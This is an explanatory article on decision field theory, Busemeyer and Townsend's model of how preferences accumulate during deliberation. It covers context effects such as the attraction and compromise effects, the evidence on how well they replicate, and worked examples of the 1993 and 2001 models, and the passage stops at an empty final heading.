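# Decision field theory: a model of how preferences form during deliberation

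## Choices that a fixed scale of value cannot explain

Decision field theory (DFT) is a mathematical model of how people make choices. In the model, preferences build up over time as attention moves between the possible outcomes or features of the options, and the person chooses when one preference is strong enough or time runs out. The psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published it in 1993 for choices between two options, and *Multialternative Decision Field Theory* (Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend, 2001) extended it to three or more.

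Most older theories of choice have no such process in them. They attach a number, a utility, to each option, and the person takes the option with the highest number. For gambles the standard theory is expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived from a set of axioms in the 1940s. It multiplies the utility u of each possible outcome x by the outcome's probability p and adds up the results:

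EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Suppose a person's utility for a sum of money is its square root. A coin toss for $100 or nothing then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as a sure $25. Because nothing in the formula varies, she always chooses a sure $30 over the coin toss and the coin toss over a sure $20.

Real people sometimes choose differently when offered the same options again. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) report in their review, *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, that people typically change their choice for about a quarter of repeated pairs of gambles, at least when the two gambles have similar expected values and different risks. The economist John Hey had 53 people answer the same hundred questions about gambles in five sessions, for real money. On average, they changed 11% of their answers between the first and second sessions, and 9% between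 the fourth and fifth. Only one person gave identical answers in the last three sessions. Some of these changes may be due to indifference, since Hey made people pick a gamble even when they had no preference.

Random utility theories deal with the inconsistency by adding noise. Each option keeps a stable value v, a random error joins it on each occasion, and the person takes whichever total is higher at that moment:

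U(A) = v(A) + error, and P(A | {A, B}) = P(U(A) > U(B))

Here P(A | {A, B}) is the probability of choosing A from a menu of A and B. If the two values are close, the errors often reverse their order. In 1959 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a rule in which the values V are fixed and the choice itself is random. Each option's probability of being chosen is its share of the total value on the menu, so P(A | {A, B}) = V(A) / (V(A) + V(B)). In both kinds of theory, an option's value, or its spread of values, does not depend on the other options on the menu.

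### Adding up evidence over time

Neither kind of theory accounts for how long a decision takes. Yet people take longer over close decisions, and they contradict themselves more often on the decisions that take longer. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, measured how hard the trade-off was in each choice, using large sets of choices between goods, gambles and delayed payments. People were 15 percentage points more likely to give inconsistent answers to the hardest problems than to the easiest, and the same measure predicted their response times. People's choices also depend on how long they think. Rieskamp and colleagues cite several experiments in which an inferior third option swayed people more when they deliberated longer.

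Psychologists already used sequential sampling models, which describe how a decision develops over time, to study how people detect faint signals, recognise items from memory and sort objects into categories. In these models, the decision maker takes in noisy pieces of information one after another and adds them up until the total reaches a threshold. In a simple example, each piece favours option A with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.4. The decision maker adds a point for A or subtracts one for B, and chooses A if the total reaches +3 or B if it reaches −3. She chooses A 77% of the time, after about eight pieces on average. If 80% of the pieces favour A, she chooses it 98% of the time, after about five pieces on average. If she is hurried and stops at +1 or −1, she decides after a single piece, and with the original 60% her chance of choosing A drops from 77% to 60%.

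One mechanism therefore produces inconsistent choices, slow decisions between closely matched options, and the effect of haste. DFT applies this mechanism to preferences. In the theory, the noise comes from wandering attention, and time pressure lowers the threshold for making a choice.

### Two principles about menus

The more damaging evidence against fixed values comes from changing the menu. Let T be a menu and U a larger menu that contains everything in T and something more. Independence from irrelevant alternatives is the principle that the addition cannot reverse the order of two options x and y:

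if P(x | T) > P(y | T), then P(x | U) > P(y | U)

Economists often use a stricter form, due to Luce, in which the ratio P(x | T) / P(y | T) has to stay the same in U. The other principle, regularity, is that adding an option never raises the share of an old one:

P(x | U) ≤ P(x | T)

Any random utility theory implies regularity, because an existing option that comes out best of three must also be the better of the original two. Data that violate regularity always violate the ratio form of independence as well, since if the ratios hold, any share the new option takes reduces the share of every existing option by the same proportion. Data can violate either regularity or the order form of independence without violating the other.

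A version of independence also applies to choices between two options. If people choose gamble A more often than gamble B against one common alternative, they should choose A at least as often as B against another. Busemeyer tested this in 1985 with two gambles that each averaged zero, one with a typical swing of 5 cents and the other of 50 cents. Against a sure loss of one cent, people chose the low-risk gamble 75% of the time and the high-risk gamble 56%. Against a sure gain of one cent, they chose the low-risk gamble 30% of the time and the high-risk gamble 50%. Giving each gamble a single fixed value cannot explain this reversal. One cent has more effect on choices involving the low-risk gamble because it is larger relative to that gamble's swings.

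### A third car

The failures of a fixed scale of value in choices among three options have names. Roe and colleagues illustrate them with cars that differ in quality and economy. The ratings below, out of ten, serve only to set each car's position on these attributes.

| Car | Quality | Economy | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | high quality, thirsty |
| B | 2 | 8 | low quality, economical |
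| S | 9 | 1 | near A, and about as good overall |
| D | 7 | 1 | near A, and worse on both attributes |
| C | 5 | 5 | halfway between A and B |

In a hypothetical market with two cars, 55% of buyers choose A and 45% choose B. When S is added, the buyers who wanted quality split evenly between A and S, at 27.5% each, while B keeps its 45% and becomes the most popular car. This is the similarity effect, in which a new option takes more share from the options it resembles than from the others. Luce's rule does not predict this. If A and S each have a value of 55 and B has a value of 45, the rule gives shares of 35.5%, 35.5% and 29%, with A still ahead of B. The similarity effect violates independence but does not violate regularity, since neither A's share nor B's rose. It rules out every model that gives each option one fixed value and makes choice depend only on those values. It also rules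 out the simplest random utility models, in which the errors of different options are unrelated. Later versions, in which similar options have correlated errors, can account for the effect.

The economist Gérard Debreu described such a case in 1960, with two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony and one of a Debussy quartet. Amos Tversky in 1972 and Lennart Sjöberg in 1977 provided the experimental evidence. In a related 1971 experiment, David Rumelhart and James Greeno asked people which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour. If people choose P over Q and Q over R at least half the time each, a fixed scale requires that they choose P over R at least as often as the larger of those two percentages. Rumelhart and Greeno's participants broke this rule in 46% of the possible triplets. Some violations would occur by chance, because the percentages are estimates, but Rieskamp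 and colleagues find the evidence against the rule overwhelming across many studies.

Tversky's own explanation was a model called elimination by aspects. The person picks one desirable feature at random, with important features more likely to be picked, and eliminates every option that lacks it. She repeats this until one option remains. In the car example, let high quality have a weight of 55 and good economy a weight of 45. Quality comes up first with probability 0.55, which eliminates B and leaves minor features to decide between A and S about evenly. Economy comes up first with probability 0.45, and B wins at once. A and S are therefore each chosen about 27.5% of the time, and B 45%. DFT also assumes that attention jumps between attributes.

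In the attraction effect, adding car D raises A's share, even though hardly anyone would choose D. D is an asymmetrically dominated decoy, meaning that it is worse than A on both attributes but not worse than B on both. Elimination by aspects predicts that A's share stays at 55%, because D has no merit that A lacks and so is never chosen over A.

Luce wrote in 1977 that regularity was the one general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had contradicted. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) gave 153 business students choices among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets, each described by two attributes. One beer problem offered a six-pack at $1.80 with a quality rating of 50, another at $2.60 with a rating of 70, and a decoy at $1.80 with a rating of 40. Comparing groups with and without a decoy, they found that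 the decoy raised the share of the option that dominated it by 9.2 percentage points on average, with increases in 18 of 24 cases. One car's share went from 44% to 66%, although only 38 people saw that decoy. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was much smaller. The dominating option's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without. Huber and colleagues suspected that many students had repeated their earlier answers.

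Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, replicated the effect with 372 marketing students. One car had a ride-quality score of 83 and got 24 miles per gallon, while the other scored 73 and got 33. The first car's share of choices was 39% when only these two were offered, 62% when a decoy that it dominated was added, and 23% when the added decoy was dominated by the other car. Results like these violate regularity, which rules out elimination by aspects and random utility models in general, including the later versions with shared errors.

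Car C illustrates the compromise effect. Buyers may be evenly divided between any two of A, B and C, yet C, the middle option, sells best when all three are offered. Simonson predicted this from the idea that people who are unsure of their preferences choose the option they can most easily justify. Across five product classes, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points larger when it was the middle option, and nine of the 11 differences were statistically significant. A calculator with 16 functions got 26% of choices as an extreme option and 48% as the middle one. For calculator batteries, Simonson described a third battery that was unavailable, so it could not take any sales itself. The 12-hour battery still got 66% of choices when the unavailable one made it the middle option, compared with 40% when it was an extreme.

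The compromise effect violates independence but need not violate regularity. Rieskamp and colleagues prove that elimination by aspects cannot produce it. In Tversky and Simonson's 1993 model, people compare options directly, and large disadvantages weigh more heavily than large advantages. This model explains the attraction and compromise effects but not the similarity effect. Each effect then had an explanation, but no theory explained all three. The 2001 extension of DFT was meant to do so through shifting attention and competition between similar options.

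### How well the effects replicate

Most of the dispute is about the attraction effect. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies in which people could see or taste at least one attribute, or read about it without numbers. None of the studies, which had between 68 and 681 participants, showed the effect. When people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, adding a watered-down grape drink lowered the share who chose normal grape from 53% to 39%. The attraction effect predicts an increase, but the drop may be due to chance (p = .06).

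Follow-up experiments by Frederick and colleagues are more informative because they changed only how the options were presented. In one experiment with 507 participants, adding a decoy raised the share choosing a risky gamble from 14% to 28% when the winning probabilities were given as numbers, but only from 24% to 26% when they were shown as shaded areas on a wheel. In a second experiment with 791 participants, the share rose from 21% to 37% with numbers and from 34% to 35% with wheels. Decoys also had a larger effect on choices between televisions when picture quality was given as a rating than when it was shown in photographs. Frederick and colleagues concluded that the effect hardly exists outside tables of numbers.

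The attraction effect probably does not depend only on whether the options are described with numbers or pictures. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) lists several studies that found large effects with graphs in place of numbers, and a probability wheel is itself a kind of graph. Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth (2021), in *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, accept that all three context effects are widespread, and not only in humans, but note that they can change with seemingly irrelevant details of an experiment, such as the arrangement of the options on the screen, the concreteness of the attributes and the time for deliberation. Measurement problems add to the confusion, since Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022), in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, found flaws in a common way of scoring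 the effects.

Newer results mostly support the attraction effect. In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fixed their design in advance and systematically varied the display. They found the effect across their conditions, but its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether the display used numbers or graphs. In *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent* (2025), laypeople decided which patient should get a scarce treatment. Among those who passed an attention check, adding a patient who was a worse candidate than patient B raised B's share from 39% to 47%. The rise was clear for ventilators but not significant for the drug remdesivir. Clinicians also showed the attraction effect. Laypeople did not show the compromise effect.

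Evidence from actual shopping is more limited. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (2025) reports that British wine buyers favoured bottles that were both better and cheaper than others in the choice set, especially bottles that dominated more of the alternatives. Such a bottle would sell well on any theory, and nobody assigned the decoys at random, so the purchases are weaker evidence about regularity than an experiment would be. The bias was much weaker among people who bought wine often.

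## The 1993 model of choice between two options

DFT takes its name from the psychologist Kurt Lewin's "field theory" of the 1930s, which treated conflict as a contest between forces that draw a person towards some outcomes and drive her away from others. Neal Miller studied such conflicts in animals in the 1940s. A rat that has found food and received electric shocks at the end of an alley typically runs part of the way and then hesitates, because the urge to avoid the shock rises more steeply near the goal than the urge to reach the food. Townsend and Busemeyer turned these ideas into equations in 1989. Their first model had no randomness (Busemeyer and Diederich, 2002, *Survey of decision field theory*), and they soon rebuilt it as a random process so that it could describe choices.

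Busemeyer and Townsend (1993), in *Decision Field Theory*, built the full model in seven stages. They started with expected utility and added one parameter at a time, each to explain something the previous stage could not. Panchal's engineering lectures at Purdue University, also titled *Decision Field Theory*, illustrate the stages with two gambles that depend on the same two events. The left-hand gamble pays 200 in the first event and loses 200 in the second. The right-hand gamble loses 500 in the first and pays 500 in the second. The gambles could stand for two treatments, and the events for two diseases a patient might have.

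### From expected utility to a random walk

At the first stage, the person gives each event a weight, works out the expected utility of each gamble and chooses the gamble with the higher value. If utility equals money and the weights are 0.45 and 0.55, the left-hand gamble is worth −20 and the right-hand one +50. The difference, d = 70, gives the direction of preference, so the person chooses the right-hand gamble every time.

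In the second stage, the weights fluctuate as her attention moves. In the simplest case, she thinks about one event at a time. The right-hand gamble is ahead by 500 − (−200) = 700 when she thinks about the second event and behind by 700 when she thinks about the first. These momentary differences are called differences in valence. If she attends to the second event with probability 0.55, their mean is still 70, but they now have a variance, σ². Their standard deviation is about 696, or about ten times the mean. A person who acted on a single thought would choose the right-hand gamble 55% of the time. At this stage, the model is a random utility theory in which the noise comes from shifts in attention.

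At the third stage she keeps thinking, and the valence differences add up to a preference state P:

P(n) = P(n − 1) + [V_R(n) − V_L(n)]

She chooses the right-hand gamble when P reaches a threshold +θ, and the left-hand one when P reaches −θ. With steps of 700, the model gives the following results.

| Threshold | Chooses right-hand gamble | Average number of samples | Chooses right-hand gamble if P starts one step towards the left |
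|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 55% | 1 | 0% |
| 3 steps | 65% | 8.8 | 47% |
| 5 steps | 73% | 23.2 | 64% |

The second and third columns show the speed-accuracy trade-off, where accuracy means choosing the option that is better by the person's own values. The average number of samples is (θ/d) × (2p − 1), where p is the probability of choosing the right-hand gamble. Busemeyer and Townsend (1992), in *Fundamental derivations from decision field theory*, proved that a higher threshold always makes choosing the better option more likely if preference starts at zero and drifts in the same direction throughout. People presumably lower their thresholds under time pressure and raise them when the decision matters.

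If the person starts out neutral, however, haste can only lower the better option's share towards 50%, not below it. The fourth stage therefore adds a starting point, z, which reflects habit or past experience. In the last column of the table, the person starts one step towards the left-hand gamble. She usually chooses that gamble when the threshold is three steps, but the other when it is five. Busemeyer and Townsend give the example of a shopper comparing a familiar product with a better new one. In a hurry she buys the familiar product, but with more time the new product's advantages can outweigh her initial preference.

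### Decay, goal gradients and real time

In the model so far, the order of a person's thoughts makes no difference to the total. The fifth stage multiplies the old preference state by (1 − s), where s is the growth-decay rate, before adding each new valence difference. Recent thoughts count for more if s is positive, and early thoughts count for more if it is negative. With s = 0.1, a thought from ten samples ago has about 35% of its original effect.

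Decay also limits the benefit of long deliberation. In the example, the average preference state levels off at d/s = 700, the size of a single step, because decay then removes as much as the average new sample adds. If the person has to answer at a set time and picks whichever gamble is ahead, her chance of choosing the right-hand gamble without decay is about 84% after 100 samples and keeps rising towards 100%. With s = 0.1, it never gets much above 67%. Busemeyer and Townsend cite a 1973 study of recognition memory in which accuracy levelled off in this way. But a plateau is weak evidence for decay, because Roger Ratcliff's 1978 model of memory produces one without decay by letting the mean difference vary from trial to trial.

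The sixth stage adds Miller's observation that a consequence matters more as the person gets closer to committing herself to it. Her distance from choosing the right-hand gamble is θ − P, and from choosing the left-hand one it is θ + P. The model multiplies each reward by 1 − a × distance and each punishment by 1 − b × distance, where b is usually larger than a because avoidance has the steeper gradient.

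When both options are unpleasant, leaning towards one makes its drawbacks grow in the person's mind and those of the other fade, which pushes her back to the middle. When both are attractive, leaning towards one makes it more attractive still, and she decides quickly. The theory explains in this way why people take longer to choose between two evils than between two goods, even when the average difference is the same. The two gambles in the example mix gains and losses. Collecting the terms that contain P shows that each unit of preference changes the next average valence difference by 365a − 335b. If b is more than about 9% larger than a, this pulls preference back towards neutral, much as decay does. A single parameter, c, stands for this net effect of the goal gradients.

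The last stage converts samples into time. The time unit h is how long it takes to bring one pair of consequences to mind and compare them. With the gradients contained in the valences, the complete update is:

P(t + h) = (1 − sh)P(t) + [V_R(t + h) − V_L(t + h)]

If h were a fifth of a second, the decisions at thresholds of three and five steps would take about 1.8 and 4.6 seconds on average. When Busemeyer and Townsend fit the model to data, they make h as small as the calculation needs rather than estimating it. As h shrinks to zero, the model becomes an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a random walk in continuous time that is pulled towards a resting point. Classical expected utility is an extreme case of this process, in which the noise vanishes and preference settles instantly.

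### Attention that starts in one place

A biased starting point is one explanation for reversals under time pressure. Adele Diederich proposed another in 1997, in her multiattribute version of DFT. In her version, attention tends to begin with the most important attribute. At each moment after that, it stays on the current attribute with a fixed probability and otherwise switches to another.

Busemeyer and Diederich describe an employee choosing between two health insurance plans that differ in cost and quality. In a simplified case without noise, her first ten samples are of cost, and each adds 1 to her preference for plan A. Later samples are of quality, and each adds 3 in favour of plan B. With a threshold of 8, she chooses A after eight samples, before considering quality. With a threshold of 12, her preference for A peaks at 10 and then falls, and she chooses B after 18 samples. Reversals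 should therefore appear when the main attribute slightly favours one option and a lesser attribute strongly favours the other. Ola Svenson and Anne Edland in 1987, and later Diederich, reported reversals of this general kind under time pressure.

Attention switching also explains why people generally take longer to reach the choice they make less often. A simple random walk with a neutral start does not predict this. In the two-gamble example, it predicts that choices of the left-hand gamble are rarer but take just as long on average. But if attention starts on the main attribute, the more popular option tends to be chosen early, and the other is chosen mostly when deliberation lasts long enough for attention to move. This difference in decision times disappears if attention never switches or switches so fast that the attributes blend together.

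### Transitivity and dominance

Rumelhart and Greeno's participants often broke a rule called strong stochastic transitivity when choosing between celebrities. Fixed values imply this rule because, if A is worth more than B and B more than C, the gap in value between A and C is wider than the gap between A and B or between B and C.

In DFT, the result depends on the mean difference between the two options relative to the variability of that difference, which depends on how the options are paired. In the example below, gambles A and B pay similar amounts in the same events, so the difference between them hardly varies, while C's payoffs are unrelated to theirs. The last column gives the chance of choosing the better gamble after 25 samples, with no decay and a neutral start.

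| Pair | Mean advantage per sample | Standard deviation | Chooses the better gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 10 | 50 | 84% |
| B over C | 10 | 200 | 60% |
| A over C | 20 | 200 | 69% |

Strong transitivity requires the last percentage to be at least 84%, the larger of the other two. Barbara Mellers and Karen Biagini found violations of this type in 1994. The same reasoning applies to Busemeyer's one-cent experiment.

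All three percentages in the table are above 50%, as weak stochastic transitivity requires. If A has a higher average value than B, and B than C, then A also has a higher average value than C, and noise cannot reduce A's share of choices below half. Busemeyer and Diederich acknowledge that researchers have occasionally reported violations of weak stochastic transitivity, which the theory cannot accommodate. A variant of the theory can accommodate them. Busemeyer and Townsend noted in 1992 that if people compare options one dimension at a time and add up the advantages, as in a 1969 model by Tversky, the averages can favor A over B, B over C, and C over A. This variant drops the assumption that each option has its own average value.

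In DFT, variability also affects how often a person chooses a stochastically dominant gamble. One gamble stochastically dominates another if its chance of paying more than any given amount is never lower and sometimes higher. Suppose a coin toss decides whether gamble Q pays 110 or 20 and whether gamble R pays 100 or 10. Q dominates R. If both gambles pay their higher prize on heads, Q is ahead by 10 whichever side the person thinks about, and DFT predicts that she never chooses R. If Q pays its higher prize on tails instead, thinking about tails puts Q ahead by 100, while thinking about heads puts R ahead by 80. After ten samples, Q leads only 62% of the time.

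Diederich and Busemeyer (1999), in *Conflict and the Stochastic-Dominance Principle of Decision Making*, tested this prediction. People often chose the dominated gamble when the payoffs of the two gambles moved in opposite directions, and never when they moved together. The result counts against every theory in which a gamble's utility depends only on its own payoffs and probabilities. It is not evidence for DFT alone, because other theories, such as regret theory, also compare gambles event by event. Johnson and Busemeyer (2010), in *Decision making under risk and uncertainty*, describe regret theory as adding to each outcome the regret or joy of comparing it with what the other option would have paid.

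Some violations of dominance are harder for DFT to explain. Johnson and Busemeyer note that people reliably choose the dominated option in certain types of gamble, and Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025), in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, found that training did not eliminate these choices. If attention matches the probabilities and there is no starting bias, DFT predicts that people will choose the dominated gamble less than half the time, because the dominating gamble has the higher average. Wandering attention alone therefore cannot explain cases where a majority choose the dominated gamble.

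### Choosing and pricing

People can also reverse their preferences when they price options instead of choosing between them. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that many people choose a gamble with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but then put a higher price on the one they rejected.

Busemeyer and William Goldstein explained this in 1992 with a matching model, which treats pricing as a series of choices. The person considers a trial price and uses the usual choice process to decide between that amount of money and the gamble. If she chooses the gamble, she raises the price a little and tries again, and if she chooses the money, she lowers it. Each time her preference passes through neutral, she has a small probability of declaring herself indifferent and reporting the current price.

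Suppose that one gamble offers a 90% chance of $4 and another a 25% chance of $14. They are worth $3.60 and $3.50 on average, so the first has a slight edge in a direct choice. When a person is asked to price each gamble, suppose her search starts halfway up the range of payoffs, at $2 for the first and $7 for the second. At $2, nine samples in ten favour the gamble, and she soon raises the price. At $7, three samples in four favour the money, a weaker signal. With a threshold of three steps, her preference returns to neutral before she decides 46% of the time at $7, but only 20% of the time at $2. She is therefore more likely to stop at the inflated price of $7 for the risky gamble than at the low price of $2 for the safe one, so the risky gamble ends up with the higher price on average.

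Joseph Johnson and Busemeyer extended this account to buying and selling in 2005. In their version, sellers start near the top of the range and buyers near the bottom, so sellers price the same gamble higher than buyers do. The approach is attractive because a single comparison process produces both the choices and the prices.

The model requires many parameters. Busemeyer and Townsend count eight parameters for the nine data points from an experiment that collects choices, decision times and selling prices for two gambles. With ten gambles, there are 184 parameters for 245 data points. A good fit to such data is weak support for the model, so a stronger test is to estimate the parameters from one kind of data and use them to predict another.

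### A card game under time pressure

Dror, Busemeyer and Basola (1999), in *Decision making under time pressure*, ran such a test with a simplified form of blackjack. On each trial, 32 students saw two cards of their own and one of the computer's, and decided whether to take another card, aiming to beat the computer without going over 21. The students' two cards totaled anywhere from 4, where another card was safe, to 20, where it was certain to lose. Each student played the same 153 hands twice, once with instructions to think carefully and once with instructions to answer as fast as possible. They never saw who had won, so recent luck could not affect their choices.

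Sequential sampling models predict that time pressure moves choice probabilities closer to 50%. As predicted, players under time pressure took fewer cards when the risk was low and more when it was high. The odds of taking a card were roughly 1.75 times as high without time pressure as with it at totals of 12 or 13, and about a quarter lower at 18 or 19.

Dror and colleagues then estimated seven parameters of a DFT model from the 36 average choice rates and used the same values to predict decision times. The model correctly predicted that players would be slowest at middling levels of risk, and that the total at which they were slowest would be higher when the computer had a high card. It also predicted that refusing a card at a safe total would take longer than accepting one. These predictions covered only the pattern of decision times, because the model's time unit had no fixed length in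 seconds.

Under time pressure, the computer's card had almost no influence on the players. Dror and colleagues accounted for this by adding the assumption that the model ignores the card when players hurry. This assumption fits Diederich's idea that hurried people never get to the less important attributes, but the threshold alone would not have produced the result.

The experiment also tested the idea that hurried people switch to a simpler strategy. If they had followed a rule of never risking a total above 21, they would have taken fewer cards at every level of risk, yet they took more at the high levels. Occasional random guesses would reproduce the choices, because guessing also moves the rate of taking a card towards 50%. But guesses are fast, so under time pressure refusals at safe totals should have been quicker than acceptances, and they were slower. Dror and colleagues admit that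 they could not rule out every strategy. They also point out that ignoring the computer's card might count as a change of strategy, though the idea would be hard to test if defined so broadly.

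## The 2001 extension to three or more options

Between two options, a single number can track preference, because anything that moves a person towards one moves her away from the other. With three cars on offer, each car needs its own preference state. MDFT lists these states in P(t) and updates them at every time step with two equations:

V(t) = CMW(t)

P(t + 1) = SP(t) + V(t + 1)

The first equation calculates each option's valence from what the person is thinking about. The second adds the valences to what remains of the old preference states.

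The value matrix, M, holds the decision maker's rating of each option on each attribute, with a row for each option and a column for each attribute. In Roe and colleagues' main example, car A scores 1 on economy and 3 on quality, and car B scores 3 on economy and 1 on quality. W(t) holds the attention weights. At each step she thinks about one attribute, chosen at random, which gets a weight of 1 while the other gets 0. Multiplying M by W(t) therefore gives each option's rating on that attribute.

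The contrast matrix, C, compares each option with its rivals by subtracting their average rating from its own. With three options, each row has a 1 for the option itself and −½ for each rival. The valences therefore add up to zero. Roe and colleagues also add random noise to the valences to represent minor features that the ratings leave out.

The feedback matrix, S, is the new part. For A, B and a decoy close to A, it looks like this:

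| | A | B | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | −0.001 | −0.025 |
| B | −0.001 | 0.94 | −0.001 |
| Decoy | −0.025 | −0.001 | 0.94 |

The numbers on the diagonal determine memory, which is how much of its preference state each option keeps from one step to the next. Here it is 94%, which corresponds to a growth-decay rate of 0.06 in the 1993 model. The other numbers are the links between options, which are negative and are stronger between options with similar ratings. This is lateral inhibition, an idea from vision research, where neighbouring nerve cells suppress each other, making edges look sharper.

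If the links are all zero, each option's preference depends only on its own valences and the model obeys regularity, as Busemeyer and Diederich point out. Any violation of regularity in the long run must therefore come from the links.

### When deliberation stops

Under the fixed-time rule, something outside the person ends the deliberation, and she takes the option with the highest preference state at that moment. Under the threshold rule, she takes the first option whose preference state reaches a set level. The two rules can lead to different choices. In one simulated deliberation that Roe and colleagues plot, B is ahead at step 150, so a buyer whose dealer demands an answer then would take B. If she could deliberate for as long as she liked, she would take A, which reaches the threshold at step 430.

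The fixed-time rule is easier to work with because its choice probabilities can be calculated from a formula. This is possible because the preference states are sums of many small random steps, so they approximately follow a normal distribution. For the threshold rule with three options, Roe and colleagues relied on simulations of 1,000 people.

For choices among many options, Roe and colleagues added a second, lower boundary, at which the person discards an option. They simulated choices among 2, 7 and 12 options with 12 attributes each, and put the lower boundary closer to zero when there were more options. With 12 options, the simulated people discarded an average of eight after considering two attributes, and used 25% of the available information, compared with 89% when there were two options. Real people also look at a smaller share of the information when there are more options. But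 Roe and colleagues chose the boundary for each number of options themselves, so the simulation shows only that the model can reproduce this pattern.

### Similarity

The similar car, S in the earlier example, is A2 from here on, because S now stands for the feedback matrix. It scores 0.85 on economy and 3.2 on quality. The contrast matrix gives these valences for the three cars:

| Attending to | A | A2 | B |
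|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | +0.90 | +1.20 | −2.10 |
| Economy | −0.93 | −1.15 | +2.08 |

Preferences for A and A2 rise and fall together. Both are ahead of B when the person has recently thought mostly about quality, so they split those choices, but B is ahead of both when she has thought mostly about economy and doesn't have to share. Roe and colleagues set the probability of attending to quality at 0.45 and to economy at 0.43, which gives A 55% of choices and B 45% when they are the only options. Adding A2 reduces A's share to 33%, while B's hardly changes, at 43%. Under the threshold rule, with different ratings, A's share falls from 55% to 25% and B gets 35%.

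This explanation is close to Tversky's elimination by aspects. It does not require lateral inhibition, and the effect is strongest when the links are zero. It does require the main attributes to matter more than the noise. When Roe and colleagues increased the noise tenfold, A still led B by 36% to 30% after they added A2.

As in the 1993 model, similarity also affects choices between two options, because the difference between similar options varies less. Suppose a third car scores 2.5 on economy and 1.1 on quality, so it is similar to B but slightly worse overall. The model predicts that people choose B over this car 99% of the time, but choose A over it only 77% of the time, even though A is about as good as B.

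### Attraction, worked by hand

The decoy scores 0.5 on economy and 2.5 on quality, so A beats it on both. If the person divides her attention equally between the two attributes, the average ratings are 2 for A, 2 for B and 1.5 for the decoy. The mean valences follow from the contrast matrix:

- A: 2 − (2 + 1.5)/2 = 0.25
- B: 2 − (2 + 1.5)/2 = 0.25
- Decoy: 1.5 − (2 + 2)/2 = −0.5

A and B gain equally from the comparison with a poor car, so any difference between them must come from the feedback matrix. After one step, the mean preference states equal the mean valences. At the second step, A keeps 0.94 × 0.25 = 0.235 and gains another 0.25. The decoy's negative state, passed through its negative link to A, adds −0.025 × −0.5 = +0.0125. B's link to the decoy is 25 times weaker and adds only 0.0005. The link between A and B has a negligible effect.

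| Mean preference state | A | B | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 step | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| After 2 steps | 0.50 | 0.49 | −0.98 |
| After 10 steps | 2.3 | 1.9 | −4.1 |
| After 50 steps | 7.4 | 4.0 | −10.4 |
| In the long run | 9.2 | 4.2 | −12.2 |
| In the long run, without inhibition | 4.2 | 4.2 | −8.3 |

At the long-run figures, each state loses as much through decay as it gains. A gains 0.25 from its valence and 0.025 × 12.2 = 0.306 from the decoy, and loses 0.004 to B. Its net gain is 0.552, which equals its decay, 6% of 9.2. In matrix form, the long-run mean is (I − S)⁻¹μ, where μ holds the mean valences and I is the identity matrix.

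A's lead of 5 points is smaller than the usual swings in the gap between A and B, so A does not win every time. Roe and colleagues calculate that, with equal attention to quality and economy, this decoy raises A's share from 50% to 69%. When the decoy matches A on quality and is worse only on economy, and quality gets slightly more attention, A's share rises from 55% to 65%. Both results violate regularity. When Roe and colleagues set the links to zero, A's share stays at 55% with or without the decoy.

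Busemeyer and Diederich show that if the links stay the same, A's lead grows in proportion to how bad the decoy is. But in MDFT, the link between A and the decoy weakens as the decoy moves away from A. As Roe and colleagues lowered the decoy's quality from 3 to 0.5, they weakened the link from 0.025 to 0.001, and A's share fell back from 65% to 55%. Experiments in 1991 also found that distant decoys have little or no effect.

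The same reasoning explains a finding by Huber and colleagues that a decoy works better if it is worse than A on A's weak attribute than on its strong one. A car with A's economy but worse quality is closer to B than a car with A's quality but worse economy, so it also makes B slightly more attractive.

Roe and colleagues also let A2 turn gradually into a decoy, by lowering its economy while its quality stayed at 3.2:

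| Economy of the third car | A | B | Third car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 33% | 43% | 24% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 42% | 8% |
| 0.65 | 57% | 40% | 3% |
| 0.55 | 61% | 38% | 1% |

Without the third car, A's share is 55%, so the top row shows the similarity effect and the bottom two rows show the attraction effect, with no change in any other parameter. Huber and Puto had found this kind of shift in 1983, with share coming mostly from the third option and B's share changing little. This shift is some of the better support for the model, since earlier theories dealt with the two effects separately.

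### Compromise

The middle car, C in the earlier example, scores 2 on both attributes. Its score is exactly average on either attribute, so its valence is zero apart from noise. The valences of A and B swing between +1.5 and −1.5 as attention shifts. With equal attention to both attributes, all three cars have a mean preference state of zero, and lateral inhibition cannot raise one car's mean above the others as it does when a decoy is present.

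The middle car's advantage comes from correlations. It is strongly linked to both extremes, A and B, which barely affect each other. When noise raises the preference for the middle car, preference for both extremes falls, so the middle car tends to beat both at once. When noise raises the preference for A, preference for the middle car falls but preference for B does not, so A may still lose to B. A person chooses an option only if it beats all its rivals at the same moment, and the middle car does this more often.

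Under the threshold rule, the middle car gets 48% of choices, A gets 27% and B gets 25%, although choices split evenly between any two of the cars when only those two are offered. Under the fixed-time rule, the middle car gets only 37%.

The account depends on noise as well as inhibition. Without noise, nobody would choose the middle car, because it would stay at zero while one of the extremes was always above it. For their fixed-time calculation, Roe and colleagues used the tenfold noise that removes the similarity effect. But they also tried 22 levels of noise with 22 levels of inhibition, and found large regions where a single setting could produce all three effects. Stronger inhibition increases the attraction and compromise effects and weakens the similarity effect, so people who show a strong attraction or compromise effect should tend to show a weaker similarity effect.

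### Objections to the links

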